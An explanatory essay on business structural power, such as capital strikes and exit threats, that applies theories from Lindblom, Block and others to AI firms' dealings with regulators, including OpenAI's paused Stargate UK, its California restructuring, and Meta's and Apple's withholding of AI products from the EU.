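# Capital strikes and exit threats by AI firms facing regulation

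## How control over investment gives business power over governments

In a market economy, private firms make most decisions about what to build, where to build it and how many people to hire. Governments depend on these decisions because investment brings jobs and growth and adds to the income, spending and property they can tax. Political scientists call the influence that business gains from this dependence structural power. Firms exert instrumental power, the more familiar kind, through deliberate political action such as lobbying, giving money to campaigns or placing their own people in office.

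Instrumental power alone does not explain why governments with few ties to business still make concessions to it. In *Revising State Theory* (1987), the sociologist Fred Block pointed to the left-wing parties that have governed parliamentary democracies outside the United States. Many of these parties gave few posts to capitalists, received little campaign money from business, and were less influenced by lobbyists than usual. Yet with few exceptions their governments avoided strong measures against capital, and they usually made significant concessions to business out of concern for economic stability.

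The usual explanation is the capital strike, a refusal by firms or investors to invest that puts pressure on a government, whether or not anyone planned it. Jacobin's *When Capitalists Go on Strike* (2017) lists layoffs, offshoring and the denial of loans among its forms. An exit threat is an earlier step, a statement or hint that a firm will leave a jurisdiction, or withdraw investment or products from it, if a policy goes ahead. Jacob Wallenberg, a leading Swedish industrialist, came close to making one before an election when he warned of "entrepreneurs leaving the country or electing to do other things", a remark that the political science site Good Authority treated as a textbook case of structural power. A threat is credible if the firm would gain more by carrying it out than by complying with the policy. Outsiders can find it hard to tell from a halt alone whether a firm is applying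 pressure or making an ordinary business decision, as when OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its British data-centre project.

### Lindblom's automatic penalty

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale University, set out the classic version of the argument in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He had helped to found pluralism, the theory that policy emerges from bargaining among many competing interest groups, and the book was partly a critique of that tradition. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* recounts Lindblom's conclusion that business differs from every other interest group because the whole public relies on the functions it performs. Firms organise the workforce, and their decisions largely determine employment, prices and growth. A slump can bring down a government, so every government has to care whether firms are performing these functions.

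Nobody in a market society can order a company to build a factory, so governments have to induce companies to invest. Lindblom thought that sales to customers had never been enough of an inducement, which is why governments also supply roads, tax breaks, research money, tariffs and favourable laws. An official who understands this will give business a privileged position, and "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so".

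Blokland's example is the factory that Tesla, Elon Musk's car company, built at Grünheide in the German state of Brandenburg. The project promised 12,000 jobs to begin with, in a state of about two and a half million people. Brandenburg's prime minister and economy minister, both Social Democrats, courted Musk in person. The plans required rezoning, clearing a 300-hectare forest and moving the railway station. But the state did not give Musk everything. At the start of 2022 Tesla still held only provisional permits, pending environmental tests and appeals, and the plant, which was due to begin production in July 2021, opened in March 2022.

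Lindblom's later essay "The Market as Prison" (1982), which Ferguson and Rogers reprint in *The Political Economy*, describes what happens when a government attempts something that business dislikes. Lindblom imagines designing a society to resist change, and says the cleverest design would punish any attempt at change automatically, without anyone having to decide to punish it. He finds no such mechanism in schools, churches or families, and unions must use strikes sparingly, but he thinks business already has one. Higher company taxes, pollution controls and safer cars all reduce expected profit, so firms invest less and hire fewer people. In Lindblom's own town, a chemical plant gave off a foul smell and irritated people's eyes, but both the town and the state hesitated to act because they feared the plant would move to another state.

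Businesses can exert this power without conspiring, by what Lindblom calls "simply minding one's own business." A manager who shelves an expansion because of an expected regulation punishes the public without intending to. Firms can react to the debate over a policy even if it never passes. When executives hold back investment, voters respond by removing officials, who did not make that decision.

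Lindblom thought reform was possible despite the penalty. Firms sometimes learn to live with a new rule, and governments sometimes offset the penalty, as when they attached tax benefits to environmental controls. He also thought that executives exaggerate, often predicting disaster from rules they know they can accept. He considered the carmaker Chrysler's claim that environmental regulation caused its financial troubles almost certainly false. Such exaggeration complicates the picture more than he allowed, because if officials cannot easily tell true warnings from bluffs, firms can win concessions from officials who fear the penalty, even where a policy would cost the firms little.

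### Block's chain from policy to lost office

Lindblom says that unwelcome policy reduces investment. Block traced how this happens in a 1977 essay, which his book reprints. He wanted to explain how the state could serve capitalists who have no common plan and mostly look no further than their own profits. His answer was based on what he called business confidence, investors' combined judgement of how safe and profitable a country's political and economic climate is. Each firm considers wages and market size, but also whether taxes are likely to rise, whether agencies will interfere and whether the country is stable. Foreign banks, multinational companies and currency traders make the same judgement.

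The chain then runs as follows:

1. A government adopts or proposes a policy that investors dislike, and business confidence falls.
2. Firms cut or postpone investment, each for its own reasons.
3. Economic activity declines. Tax revenue shrinks, borrowing becomes harder and unemployment rises.
4. The officials in charge lose public support, and with it either their posts or their ability to act.

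Officials tend to avoid the first step because they can foresee the last. Block called this a veto. He saw lobbying and donations as secondary influences, "the icing on the cake of class rule".

Block also described a harsher sequence, based on several twentieth-century cases including Chile under Salvador Allende. A reforming left-wing party wins an election, and traders immediately sell the currency because they expect inflation. Firms raise prices to protect their profits from higher wages, which makes the expectation come true. If the government presses on instead of reassuring investors, money leaves the country and a currency crisis follows, which the government can contain only with controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange. Those controls threaten individual owners directly. Investment drops sharply, shortages and unemployment spread, and the government loses an election or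 falls to a coup. Conspiracies may occur along the way, but he considered them unnecessary.

Block has to explain why the state grew enormously during the twentieth century despite this veto, since he describes business confidence as short-sighted enough to fall even at reforms that would help capitalism in the long run. He attributes part of this growth to pressure from workers and to officials who wanted larger powers. He explains the largest expansions by pointing to three situations in which the veto fails.

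In a major war, governments usually control international capital flows, so foreign investors' opinions matter less. Military production keeps the economy active in place of private investment, and firms that disrupted the economy would look unpatriotic. In a serious depression, activity is already so low that a further loss of business confidence would do little more damage, while the public demands recovery. During postwar reconstruction, the economy has likewise yet to revive, and officials can attend more to popular pressure than to business opinion. Once private investment recovers from a depression or a war, firms can again threaten to withhold it. On this account, the strength of the veto depends on how much investment the country stands to lose and whether the government can replace it.

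### When a tax deters investment and when it does not

Block's chain starts from the assumption that investors will invest less if a policy costs them money. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) tested that assumption with a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*. They asked whether any government can steer an economy against the interests of those who own its productive wealth. Marxists had answered that the limits on governments are structural, meaning, as Przeworski and Wallerstein explain, that they belong to the system and stay the same whoever wins the election.

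In the model, the theory is false in a static sense, when policy is settled and expected to last. Almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment if the government has suitable taxes and transfers. The theory may hold in a dynamic sense, because a redistributive policy that would do no harm once in force can still reduce investment while people are waiting for it to take effect.

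Suppose a firm spends 100 on a project that brings in 110 a year later, a return of 10%. The government taxes profits at 20% but lets the firm deduct the whole 100 from its taxable profits in the year it spends the money. If the firm has enough other profits to deduct it from, this saves 20 in tax, so the project costs the firm 80. The 110 is taxed when it comes in, which leaves 88.

| Tax rate when the firm invests | Tax rate when the money comes in | Cost after the deduction | Receipts after tax | Return |
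|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 80 | 88 | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 55 | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 80 | 55 | −31% |

With a constant rate, the state in effect pays a share of the cost and takes the same share of the proceeds. The rate cancels out, so the return is 10% whether the tax is 20% or 50%. The owners keep less money under the higher tax, but a worthwhile project is still worth doing. In the third row, the firm deducts the cost at 20% and pays tax on the proceeds at 50%. The return is then 0.5 × 1.1 / 0.8 − 1, or about −31%, so no firm would go ahead.

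The firm might well wait, though. Once the 50% rate is in force, the same project earns 10% again. So some of the investment that disappears during a tax debate may only be postponed, and a pause before a vote is weak evidence that a firm intends to stay away for good. This doesn't help the government much, because it needs to keep its majority during those months.

The dynamic effect depends on adjustment costs, which are what firms incur when they speed up or slow down their spending. *Investment Tax Incentives and Frequent Tax Reforms* (1988), a study of American corporate investment incentives from 1953 to 1986, found that expected tax changes significantly affect the incentive to invest only if these costs are low. They are usually high for a company halfway through a large construction project.

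The static result may not hold for regulation, because it depends on the tax deduction and a regulation may have no offsetting deduction. If a safety rule imposes a cost of 6 on the firm in the illustration in the year the money comes in, the return falls from 10% to 4% and stays there for as long as the rule does, at any constant tax rate. A government could restore the return with a subsidy, which is roughly what Lindblom meant by offsetting benefits. Without one, the model's reassuring static result does not carry over to regulation, and the effect depends on the size of the compliance cost relative to the profit.

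### Evidence from taxes, wages and the Obama years

How strong the effect is in practice depends on which version of the theory one tests. *Social Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2025) separates a weak version from a strong one. The weak version is only that wages cannot stay below subsistence and profits cannot stay at zero. Hardly anyone disputes it, and very different societies are possible within those limits. According to the strong version, capitalism produces a particular division of income, and any attempt to raise the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers) above its level in that division sets off an investment strike and a downturn.

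The strong version of this argument fits the evidence poorly. In a historical study of the United Kingdom, Fiorio, Mohun and Veneziani found some evidence that squeezed profits have short-run effects of this kind. But income shares varied much more than the strong version suggests, and the power resources of the different classes helped determine the outcome.

Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, tested the link to policy directly, using data on 16 affluent democracies from 1965 to 1984. Where business investment was low, corporate tax burdens tended to fall. They fell further in economic crises, when low investment also went with cuts in personal income tax. But the response was relatively small, and Swank concluded that "governments have choices". Some governments may have lowered corporate taxes as part of a wider bargain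 that also served their own voters. Even the small effect may not reflect business pressure, since governments often cut taxes in a slump to revive demand. However, a study of tax burdens cannot detect reforms that officials never proposed because they expected trouble, and those are central to Lindblom's argument.

Young, Banerjee and Schwartz (2018), in *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, examined policymaking in the executive branch under Barack Obama, who took office in 2009 amid public anger at the banks. Congress passed a financial reform law the next year, but measures such as limits on bank size and higher capital requirements were left out or weakened when agencies implemented it. The study attributes much of this to the banks' control over credit and jobs. Firms had stopped investing mainly because of the crash, but they could then use a return to investing as a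 "bargaining chip" to win changes in policy. After one such round, a warning about low confidence might be enough to win further changes.

This account combines automatic and deliberate disinvestment, which Lindblom and Block kept apart. Disinvestment is automatic when firms hold back money because a project is no longer profitable, and deliberate when they attach a demand and offer to resume investing if the government agrees. Either kind can become the other without any change in investment, so the evidence for a deliberate capital strike has to lie in the demand and the offer. Calling disinvestment a strike is weak evidence that it is one. John Boehner, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in 2011 that America's job creators were "essentially on strike", and The Nation's *Watch Out, Little Children, the 'Job Creators' Are on Strike* compared his phrase with the capital strikes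 of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. But firms with too few customers would have held back in 2011 under almost any president.

Young and colleagues acknowledge rival explanations, among them Obama's own caution, the advisers he chose, and the need to get nominees through Congress. A single case cannot show which mattered most. It does cast some doubt on Block's exception for depressions, because a deep slump seems to have given business more power. Swank's finding about crises also casts doubt on the exception, which may hold only when the state is able and willing to replace the missing investment. Jacobin's *How Capital Strikes Yanked Barack Obama's Presidency to the Right* (2020) argues that the $787 billion stimulus of 2009 was too small for the crisis and that the administration would not or could not force companies to invest. With 17% of workers unemployed or underemployed in November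 2010, the administration had to court the firms that were holding back their money.

### Why business often loses

The political scientist David Vogel thought that business power varies over time and that writers like Lindblom had wrongly treated it as constant. In *The Power of Business in America* (1983), he challenged the claim that business always has more influence than any other group, including the argument that officials must protect business confidence. Between 1965 and 1970 Congress passed as many federal consumer protection laws as in the previous 75 years, and business had initiated only a handful of them. The oil industry lost much of its long-standing influence in Washington in the 1970s. Vogel placed the low point for business as a whole in the recession of 1974–75, when fear of unemployment should have made officials most accommodating if the structural theory were right.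 Companies responded by expanding their political operations, and later in the decade more than a hundred organisations worked together to defeat a single bill on union picketing. This effort suggests that firms could not rely on structural power alone.

Lindblom never said that business always gets its way, only that "they get a great deal", and that stagnation follows when they do not get enough. A 1978 review of *Politics and Markets* in the New York Review of Books read him the same way, as arguing that firms lose particular disputes but governments cannot displease them radically if the economy is to function. But this argument fits nearly any outcome. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, as Blokland reports, compared it to Catch-22, since in it business harms democracy when it wins and the economy when it loses. A theory that explains both the laws business blocked and the laws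 it failed to block needs to predict which laws business will block.

Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke offer a better answer because they identify something that makes structural power vary. Good Authority summarises their comparison of the American and British bank rescues of 2008. The American Treasury secretary, Hank Paulson, wanted every major bank to take state capital, even those that did not need it, so that stronger banks would help cover the cost of weaker ones. When the head of Wells Fargo objected, Paulson pointed to the regulators in the room and warned him that they would declare his bank undercapitalised. Wells Fargo depended on the American market and took the money. British officials also wanted HSBC in their scheme, but HSBC, which had large deposits abroad, refused and threatened to sue the government. The British rescue cost taxpayers more than it might have, and its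 terms were less favourable to the state than those of the American rescue.

Both governments needed their banks and faced the same crisis, but the banks differed in how well they could do without the country that wanted to regulate them. The same test applies to any exit threat. A firm with customers and assets elsewhere can leave. But if a firm has a large sunk investment, meaning money already spent on assets it cannot move or recover, such as a finished data centre, it can threaten to withhold only its next investment.

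## Threats to move AI investment or headquarters

A firm's bargaining position is strongest before it has built anything, when it can compare sites in several countries and ask each for cheaper electricity or lower taxes. Its position weakens once it has spent money it can't recover. The economist Raymond Vernon called this shift of power to the host government the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies. After a company has invested in a mine or an oilfield, the terms the country offered to attract it look too generous, and the government reopens them.

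Data centres fit this pattern only in part, because most of their value lies in equipment. Kanishka Narayan, a British technology minister, put the share that goes to chips at 70–75% in evidence published in the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). A company can ship chips abroad, and it has to replace them every few years anyway. Each replacement lets it choose again where to spend, so its bargaining power fades more slowly than a mining company's.

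### Stargate UK and the Loughton data centre

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) announced on 16 September that the company would work with the chipmaker Nvidia and Nscale, a British data-centre developer, to run its models on computers in the UK for customers such as public services and banks. The commitment was loose, since OpenAI said it would "explore" taking up to 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time. The only site it named was Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, in one of the government's new AI Growth Zones, where developers get help with planning and grid connections.

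Public bodies described the plan with more confidence than the company did. North Tyneside Council's *North East AI Growth Zone taskforce launched* promised that the first phase would deploy 8,000 chips early the next year. In the UK Government's press release, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the investment would create thousands of jobs. Vernon's bargain begins with a firm that has money to commit, but here ministers had staked their reputation on the project before OpenAI had invested much in it. This gave the company some leverage for almost no money.

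OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. It said it would move forward under "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The energy complaint had substance. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reported that British industrial electricity cost more than four times as much as American. TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* noted that OpenAI had not said which regulations it meant, and suggested they might be copyright rules. The government had wanted to let AI developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out, but it backed away from the plan in March after protests from musicians and other artists.

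The government called the pause disappointing and said it was still talking to OpenAI. Narayan was more combative in written answers to Parliament, which Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026) reproduces. He said that neither energy pricing nor the regulatory environment had changed since the zone was announced, that Cobalt Park was talking to other customers, and that the programme did not depend on any single investor. A week later he added that investment decisions were "a matter for private companies".

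One answer looked more like a concession. Parallel Parliament's *Electricity* (2026) records that on 20 April the energy minister Michael Shanks said the government would consult on discounted electricity for data centres in areas with surplus supply, including the North East. But he did not say that the pause had prompted this, and the government's growth-zone policy, published the previous November, was already partly meant to ease the same problem. None of these answers offered anything on copyright. If OpenAI was bargaining, the most it can have won that month was faster progress on help the government had already planned.

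Narayan's point that nothing had changed is weaker evidence against OpenAI's explanation than it first appears. Copyright law was the same in April as in September, but by April developers could expect a less favourable law, and investors respond to expected policy too. It is less clear why copyright would have stopped this project in particular, since the dispute was about training models and Stargate UK was meant to run them. The Next Web suggested that British infrastructure might expose OpenAI to British legal claims, which is possible. In Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones called the regulatory reason "laughable", given the similar copyright issues elsewhere in Europe.

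OpenAI also had its own reasons to spend less. It was preparing to go public, and Bloomberg linked the pause to a wider effort to rein in its spending plans. Semafor reported that the company was not planning to expand its main Stargate site in Texas either. A month before the pause, OpenAI had reorganised the Stargate team to rent more servers from cloud companies and build fewer data centres itself, according to Data Centre Review's *OpenAI puts Stargate UK on pause, cites ‘high energy costs’*. British regulation cannot explain the changes in Texas or in the company's general strategy.

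There may have been little work to pause. Computer Weekly found no planning application and no construction under way for data-centre capacity at Cobalt Park. In July 2026 the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project (summarised in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, Stan, 2026). A company close to committing billions of pounds to a site would normally have visited it.

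As OpenAI withdrew, another developer in the same region, QTS, confirmed its £10 billion scheme near Blyth, Place North East's *QTS doubles down as OpenAI pauses North East data centre ambitions* reported. QTS, a data-centre company owned by the investment firm Blackstone, faced the same national electricity market and was willing to go ahead. The comparison is imperfect, because QTS builds data centres for other companies to use and has little reason to care about the copyright rules for training models.

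Six months later Microsoft withdrew from a different Nscale project, a planned data centre at Loughton in Essex. It had agreed in 2025 to lease computing capacity there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). Collins's *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (2026) noted that Microsoft was the only customer Nscale had publicly announced. The stated reason for the withdrawal was power supply. The £2 billion site could not get enough electricity from the grid until the 2030s, according to Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026).

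Microsoft's explanation is easier to believe because evidence for it was published before the company confirmed that it was leaving. In July, the press reported the power shortage at Loughton. *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026) described the delay on 3 October, about two weeks before Microsoft's confirmation. The problem was also national. The Next Web put the wait for a British grid connection at three to eight years, while the building takes 18 to 24 months. Microsoft does not seem to have asked ministers for anything in return for coming back.

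OpenAI named conditions for its return, which is one sign of a deliberate capital strike. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the government, told Computer Weekly that the pause might be a way to press for clearer support. But a company that is simply short of cash has the same reason to name conditions. Before a share sale, blaming electricity prices is less embarrassing than admitting to overstretched plans, and the complaint might bring in a subsidy. OpenAI most likely made an ordinary business decision and described it in a way that put pressure on the government.

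Both withdrawals pushed the government towards cheaper and faster power, as Block's account of business confidence would predict, so its response can't show why either company withdrew. *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (Chen, 2026) reported that in November 2026, after both companies had pulled back, Britain's growth minister said data-centre building would continue as "essential infrastructure".

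### OpenAI and California

The best-documented talk of moving an AI company's headquarters concerned OpenAI's corporate structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. In 2025 it wanted to convert that arm into a company with ordinary shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could sue to stop the conversion or attach conditions to it. About $19 billion of funding depended on the conversion.

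In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the plan. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. The company also told the San Francisco Chronicle that it had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). This denial is compatible with the report, because executives can discuss leaving as a last resort without planning to do it. The attorney general can also learn of such a discussion from a newspaper without anyone making a threat.

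The threat would not have been very credible. OpenAI had assembled nearly 800,000 square feet of office space in San Francisco, according to Hoodline, and it relied on the city's supply of AI researchers. Moving would also have done little to escape the review, because California's attorney general supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California, and Delaware officials would still have had a role in it. The threat could have worked only by making officials worry about lost jobs and taxes.

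The two sides settled in October. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI lists the company's economic value before any of the terms: thousands of jobs, more than a billion dollars a year of benefit to the state, and "material local and state tax revenue". None of this bears directly on the legal issue, which was whether a charity's assets were being used properly.

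The first term commits OpenAI to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new company in California. But this commitment is subject to the nonprofit board's freedom to advance its mission and to both boards' legal duties under Delaware law. A later term requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general only 21 days' written notice before it consents to a move. If the directors decided that their duties required them to leave, the attorney general could at best challenge the decision in court.

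On the day of the announcement, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he had told the attorney general, Rob Bonta, two weeks earlier that OpenAI would not "do what those other companies do and threaten to leave if sued". Even a promise not to threaten reminds the listener that the company could leave. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, considered Altman's account at odds with what executives had been telling the Wall Street Journal, but both could be true if OpenAI dropped the idea of leaving between September and the meeting with Bonta.

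Staying in California presumably became a term of the deal because the state valued it, and OpenAI would give up little by offering it if it meant to stay anyway. The term doesn't prove that California approved the deal because it feared OpenAI would leave. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that Delaware also declined to object. Delaware had far fewer OpenAI jobs to lose, although it also had a stake, since it earns a good deal from registering companies. OpenAI also used instrumental power. Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) describes a heavy lobbying campaign before the approval.

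Both sides made concessions. OpenAI had already agreed in May, after talks with the two attorneys general, that the nonprofit would keep control. Under the October terms, a safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, and the company's directors may consider only the mission when they make safety decisions. In return, OpenAI got rid of the profit caps, which could eventually have been worth trillions of dollars to the nonprofit, according to Obsolete. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported critics' doubts about whether the nonprofit would have real control.

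### State laws on AI safety

Developers have also warned of departures when states proposed safety rules. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and exposed them to lawsuits if their models caused severe harm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. His warning had much of the effect of an exit threat, but he was predicting what other people would do and did not commit OpenAI to anything.

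Wiener replied that moving would not avoid the bill, because it covered any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. The same is true of most laws of this type. They regulate products rather than where those products are made, so a developer can escape them only by giving up the customers they cover. In California, that would mean leaving a market of nearly 40 million people.

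Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were, but he began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. It is impossible to tell from outside whether warnings about companies leaving influenced him. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic had endorsed it. After the law took effect in January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco and continued to sell their models in the state. This is only modest evidence that the earlier warnings were empty, since SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have.

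Critics of New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, predicted that developers would withhold their best models from the state. Alex Bores, the assembly member who sponsored it, said in 2025 that he saw no economic reason for them to do so. The law does not apply until January 2027, so developers have not yet had to decide whether to withhold models because of it.

### Tax breaks for data centres in Virginia

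States compete openly for data centres. Virginia, which has the largest concentration of them in the world, exempts their equipment from sales tax. In a 2024 report, the legislature's audit commission put the cost of the exemption at $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. It also credited data centres with about 74,000 jobs in the state, most of them connected with construction.

The commission had estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies receiving the exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. If that is right, the companies' threat to build in another state is credible, at least for new sites. The exemption also helps explain why Vernon's bargain becomes obsolete so slowly here. It covers replacement servers as well as the first set, so a state that withdrew it would make every later upgrade more expensive, and the owner could respond by putting its next servers in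 Ohio or Texas. However, most of the jobs come during construction, so a state that already has its data centres loses relatively few jobs if an owner is slow to upgrade.

Voters may limit what companies can demand, because a threat not to build data centres has no force against people who don't want them built. In October 2026 a Virginia senator proposed a three-year statewide moratorium on data centres, according to a headline on the same page as DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*. *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake* (Combs, 2026) reports that, days after the American midterm elections that November, OpenAI offered concessions of its own, promising to change how it builds data centres.

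### How much American growth depends on AI investment

National governments have more to lose than a single state, because a general fall in AI investment could slow the whole economy. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated in 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of American GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. Without that investment, he estimated, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%.

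Furman's figure overstates how much American growth depends on AI investment, because much of the equipment is imported. GDP measures what a country produces, so if an American company spends $100 on servers and $70 of that pays for imports, investment rises by $100 but GDP rises by only $30. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, argued in early 2026 that after this correction AI investment had added almost nothing to American growth in 2025. Furman's calculation also includes much ordinary computing. And if AI companies had spent less, interest rates and electricity prices might have been lower, and other firms might have invested more.

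Trade statistics do not capture the financial side of the dependence. According to Obsolete, OpenAI struck deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in the year before its restructuring, and its collapse might bring down the stock market and perhaps the economy. A fall in share prices would hurt American households and pension funds even if every chip were imported from Taiwan.

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, cited a Wall Street Journal estimate that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth, and warned that a reversal would risk a recession. The White House was preparing an order against state AI laws at the time. Sacks could make this argument without any company threatening to leave or cut investment, though the estimate he cited would have been much lower if corrected for imports. He already favoured light regulation, so his remark is better evidence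 that officials can use the economy's dependence on AI investment as an argument than that this dependence changes their minds.

Narayan told a committee of MPs in July 2026 that Britain should buy chips from several suppliers and develop its own in a few areas, to gain more leverage over foreign companies. He also said that almost none of the £28 billion planned for the growth zones was public money, which leaves the decision to build with the companies.

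## Withholding AI products from the European Union

Product withholding means delaying a product or not offering it in one jurisdiction while selling it elsewhere. It first harms users and firms that had planned to build on the product, whereas pausing a data centre deprives a region of expected jobs and tax revenue. Few people lose their jobs when a product is withheld, so governments hear from annoyed customers long before they see the fall in employment that Lindblom and Block described. The company also immediately gives up revenue from the product, but postponing a data centre lets it keep the money it would have spent on construction.

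### Leaving the market or holding back one feature

Suppose a firm earns €2 billion a year in the EU, and a new rule would cost it €0.5 billion a year. Its threat to leave is not credible, because it would keep €1.5 billion a year by complying and nothing by leaving. Now suppose the rule affects only one new feature, which would earn €50 million a year and cost €100 million a year to make compliant. The firm would lose €50 million a year by releasing the feature, so it is better off withholding it.

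| What the firm could withhold | Yearly earnings in the EU | Yearly cost of complying | Result if it complies | Result if it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its whole business | €2 billion | €0.5 billion | €1.5 billion gain | 0 |
| One feature | €50 million | €100 million | €50 million loss | 0 |

A firm that leaves gives up all its European income, including the part that the rule barely affects, while a firm that holds back a feature can keep selling everything else. Delayed features should therefore be much more common than full exits. Many delays should also be temporary, because adapting a product is often a one-off expense. If the €100 million were a single engineering bill, the feature would earn it back in two years, and the firm would make more money by releasing it late than by withholding it permanently.

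Events since 2023 fit this prediction. The one prominent threat by an AI company to leave the EU lasted two days, and the other main disputes concerned particular models or features. Markeviciute (2026) wrote that a growing number of technology companies were delaying or withholding features in the EU. The practice may be more common than is publicly known, since a company can drop a European launch without announcing it.

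### ChatGPT in Italy and Altman's remark

The first of these disputes began at the end of March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, a country of about 59 million people. It restored the service on 28 April after publishing more about how it handled data, letting people object to their data being used for training, and asking users to confirm their age.

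On 24 May 2023, Sam Altman took a question in London about the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which was still in draft. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes him as saying, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." The draft might have classed ChatGPT and GPT-4 as "high risk", which would have brought extra safety requirements. Altman said OpenAI would try to comply, but the company itself would have judged whether it could, so officials could reasonably take his statement as a threat.

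The Decoder (2023) reported that Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said lawmakers would not be "blackmailed". On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to operate in Europe and had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

OpenAI later got much of what it wanted on this point. The final Act of 2024 does not treat general-purpose models as high risk in themselves and sets separate duties for their providers. Altman's remark probably did not cause this, because he had withdrawn it and OpenAI had been making the same argument before he spoke. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that campaigns against corporate power, credits lobbying by the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, after which France, Germany and Italy turned against strict rules for such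 models. France and Germany also had their own young AI companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

### Meta's multimodal models

Meta followed through in July 2024, when it said it would release a multimodal version of Llama, its family of freely downloadable models, but not in the EU, because regulation there was too unpredictable. A multimodal model handles images, audio or video as well as text. According to Heise online's *Meta*, it was unclear which law the company had in mind. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) traced the dispute to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Meta had planned to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts and had sent European users more than two billion notices about it. In June regulators told it to pause, and a couple of weeks later they sent it dozens of questions.

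Meta still planned to release the model in the United Kingdom, which has a nearly identical privacy law, so the wording of the GDPR can't fully explain why Meta withheld it from the EU. Meta said that European regulators took much longer than others to interpret existing law.

The decision cost Meta little, because Meta gave Llama away and continued to sell advertising in Europe. It also kept the text-only Llama 3 available there, as The Decoder noted. European companies could not use the withheld model, and companies elsewhere could not put it into products for European customers. But they could use other open models, including Mistral's, so they had less reason to put pressure on Brussels.

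Meta's licences for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models in September 2024 and for Llama 4 in April 2025 excluded companies based in the EU. Meanwhile, the dispute over training data moved in Meta's favour. In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, Europe's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion accepting that developers could sometimes train on personal data without consent. Meta began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, after a court in Cologne refused to stop it. Meta won this permission under existing law, from authorities that had to answer the question anyway, though withholding Llama may have added some urgency.

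### Apple's delayed features and Siri AI

Apple objects to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law meant to stop the largest digital platforms, or "gatekeepers", from shutting out rivals. In June 2024 Apple said the DMA would delay Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the EU. The features reached European iPhones the following spring.

Apple's *The Digital Markets Act’s impacts on EU users* (2025) gave a longer list that September. It included Live Translation, which uses AI to translate conversations through AirPods, and some features with little to do with AI, such as showing an iPhone's screen on a Mac. Apple said it had to make such features work with other companies' products before offering them to its own users, and had not found safe ways to do this for all of them. Apple argued in a filing to the European Commission, the EU's executive, that the DMA "should be repealed"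 and replaced, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple calls on EU lawmakers to repeal DMA tech regulation* (2025). The Commission replied that it had "absolutely no intention" of repealing it, Fortune (2025) reported. Live Translation reached the EU that December with the DMA still in force, which is consistent with the obstacle having been one-off engineering work.

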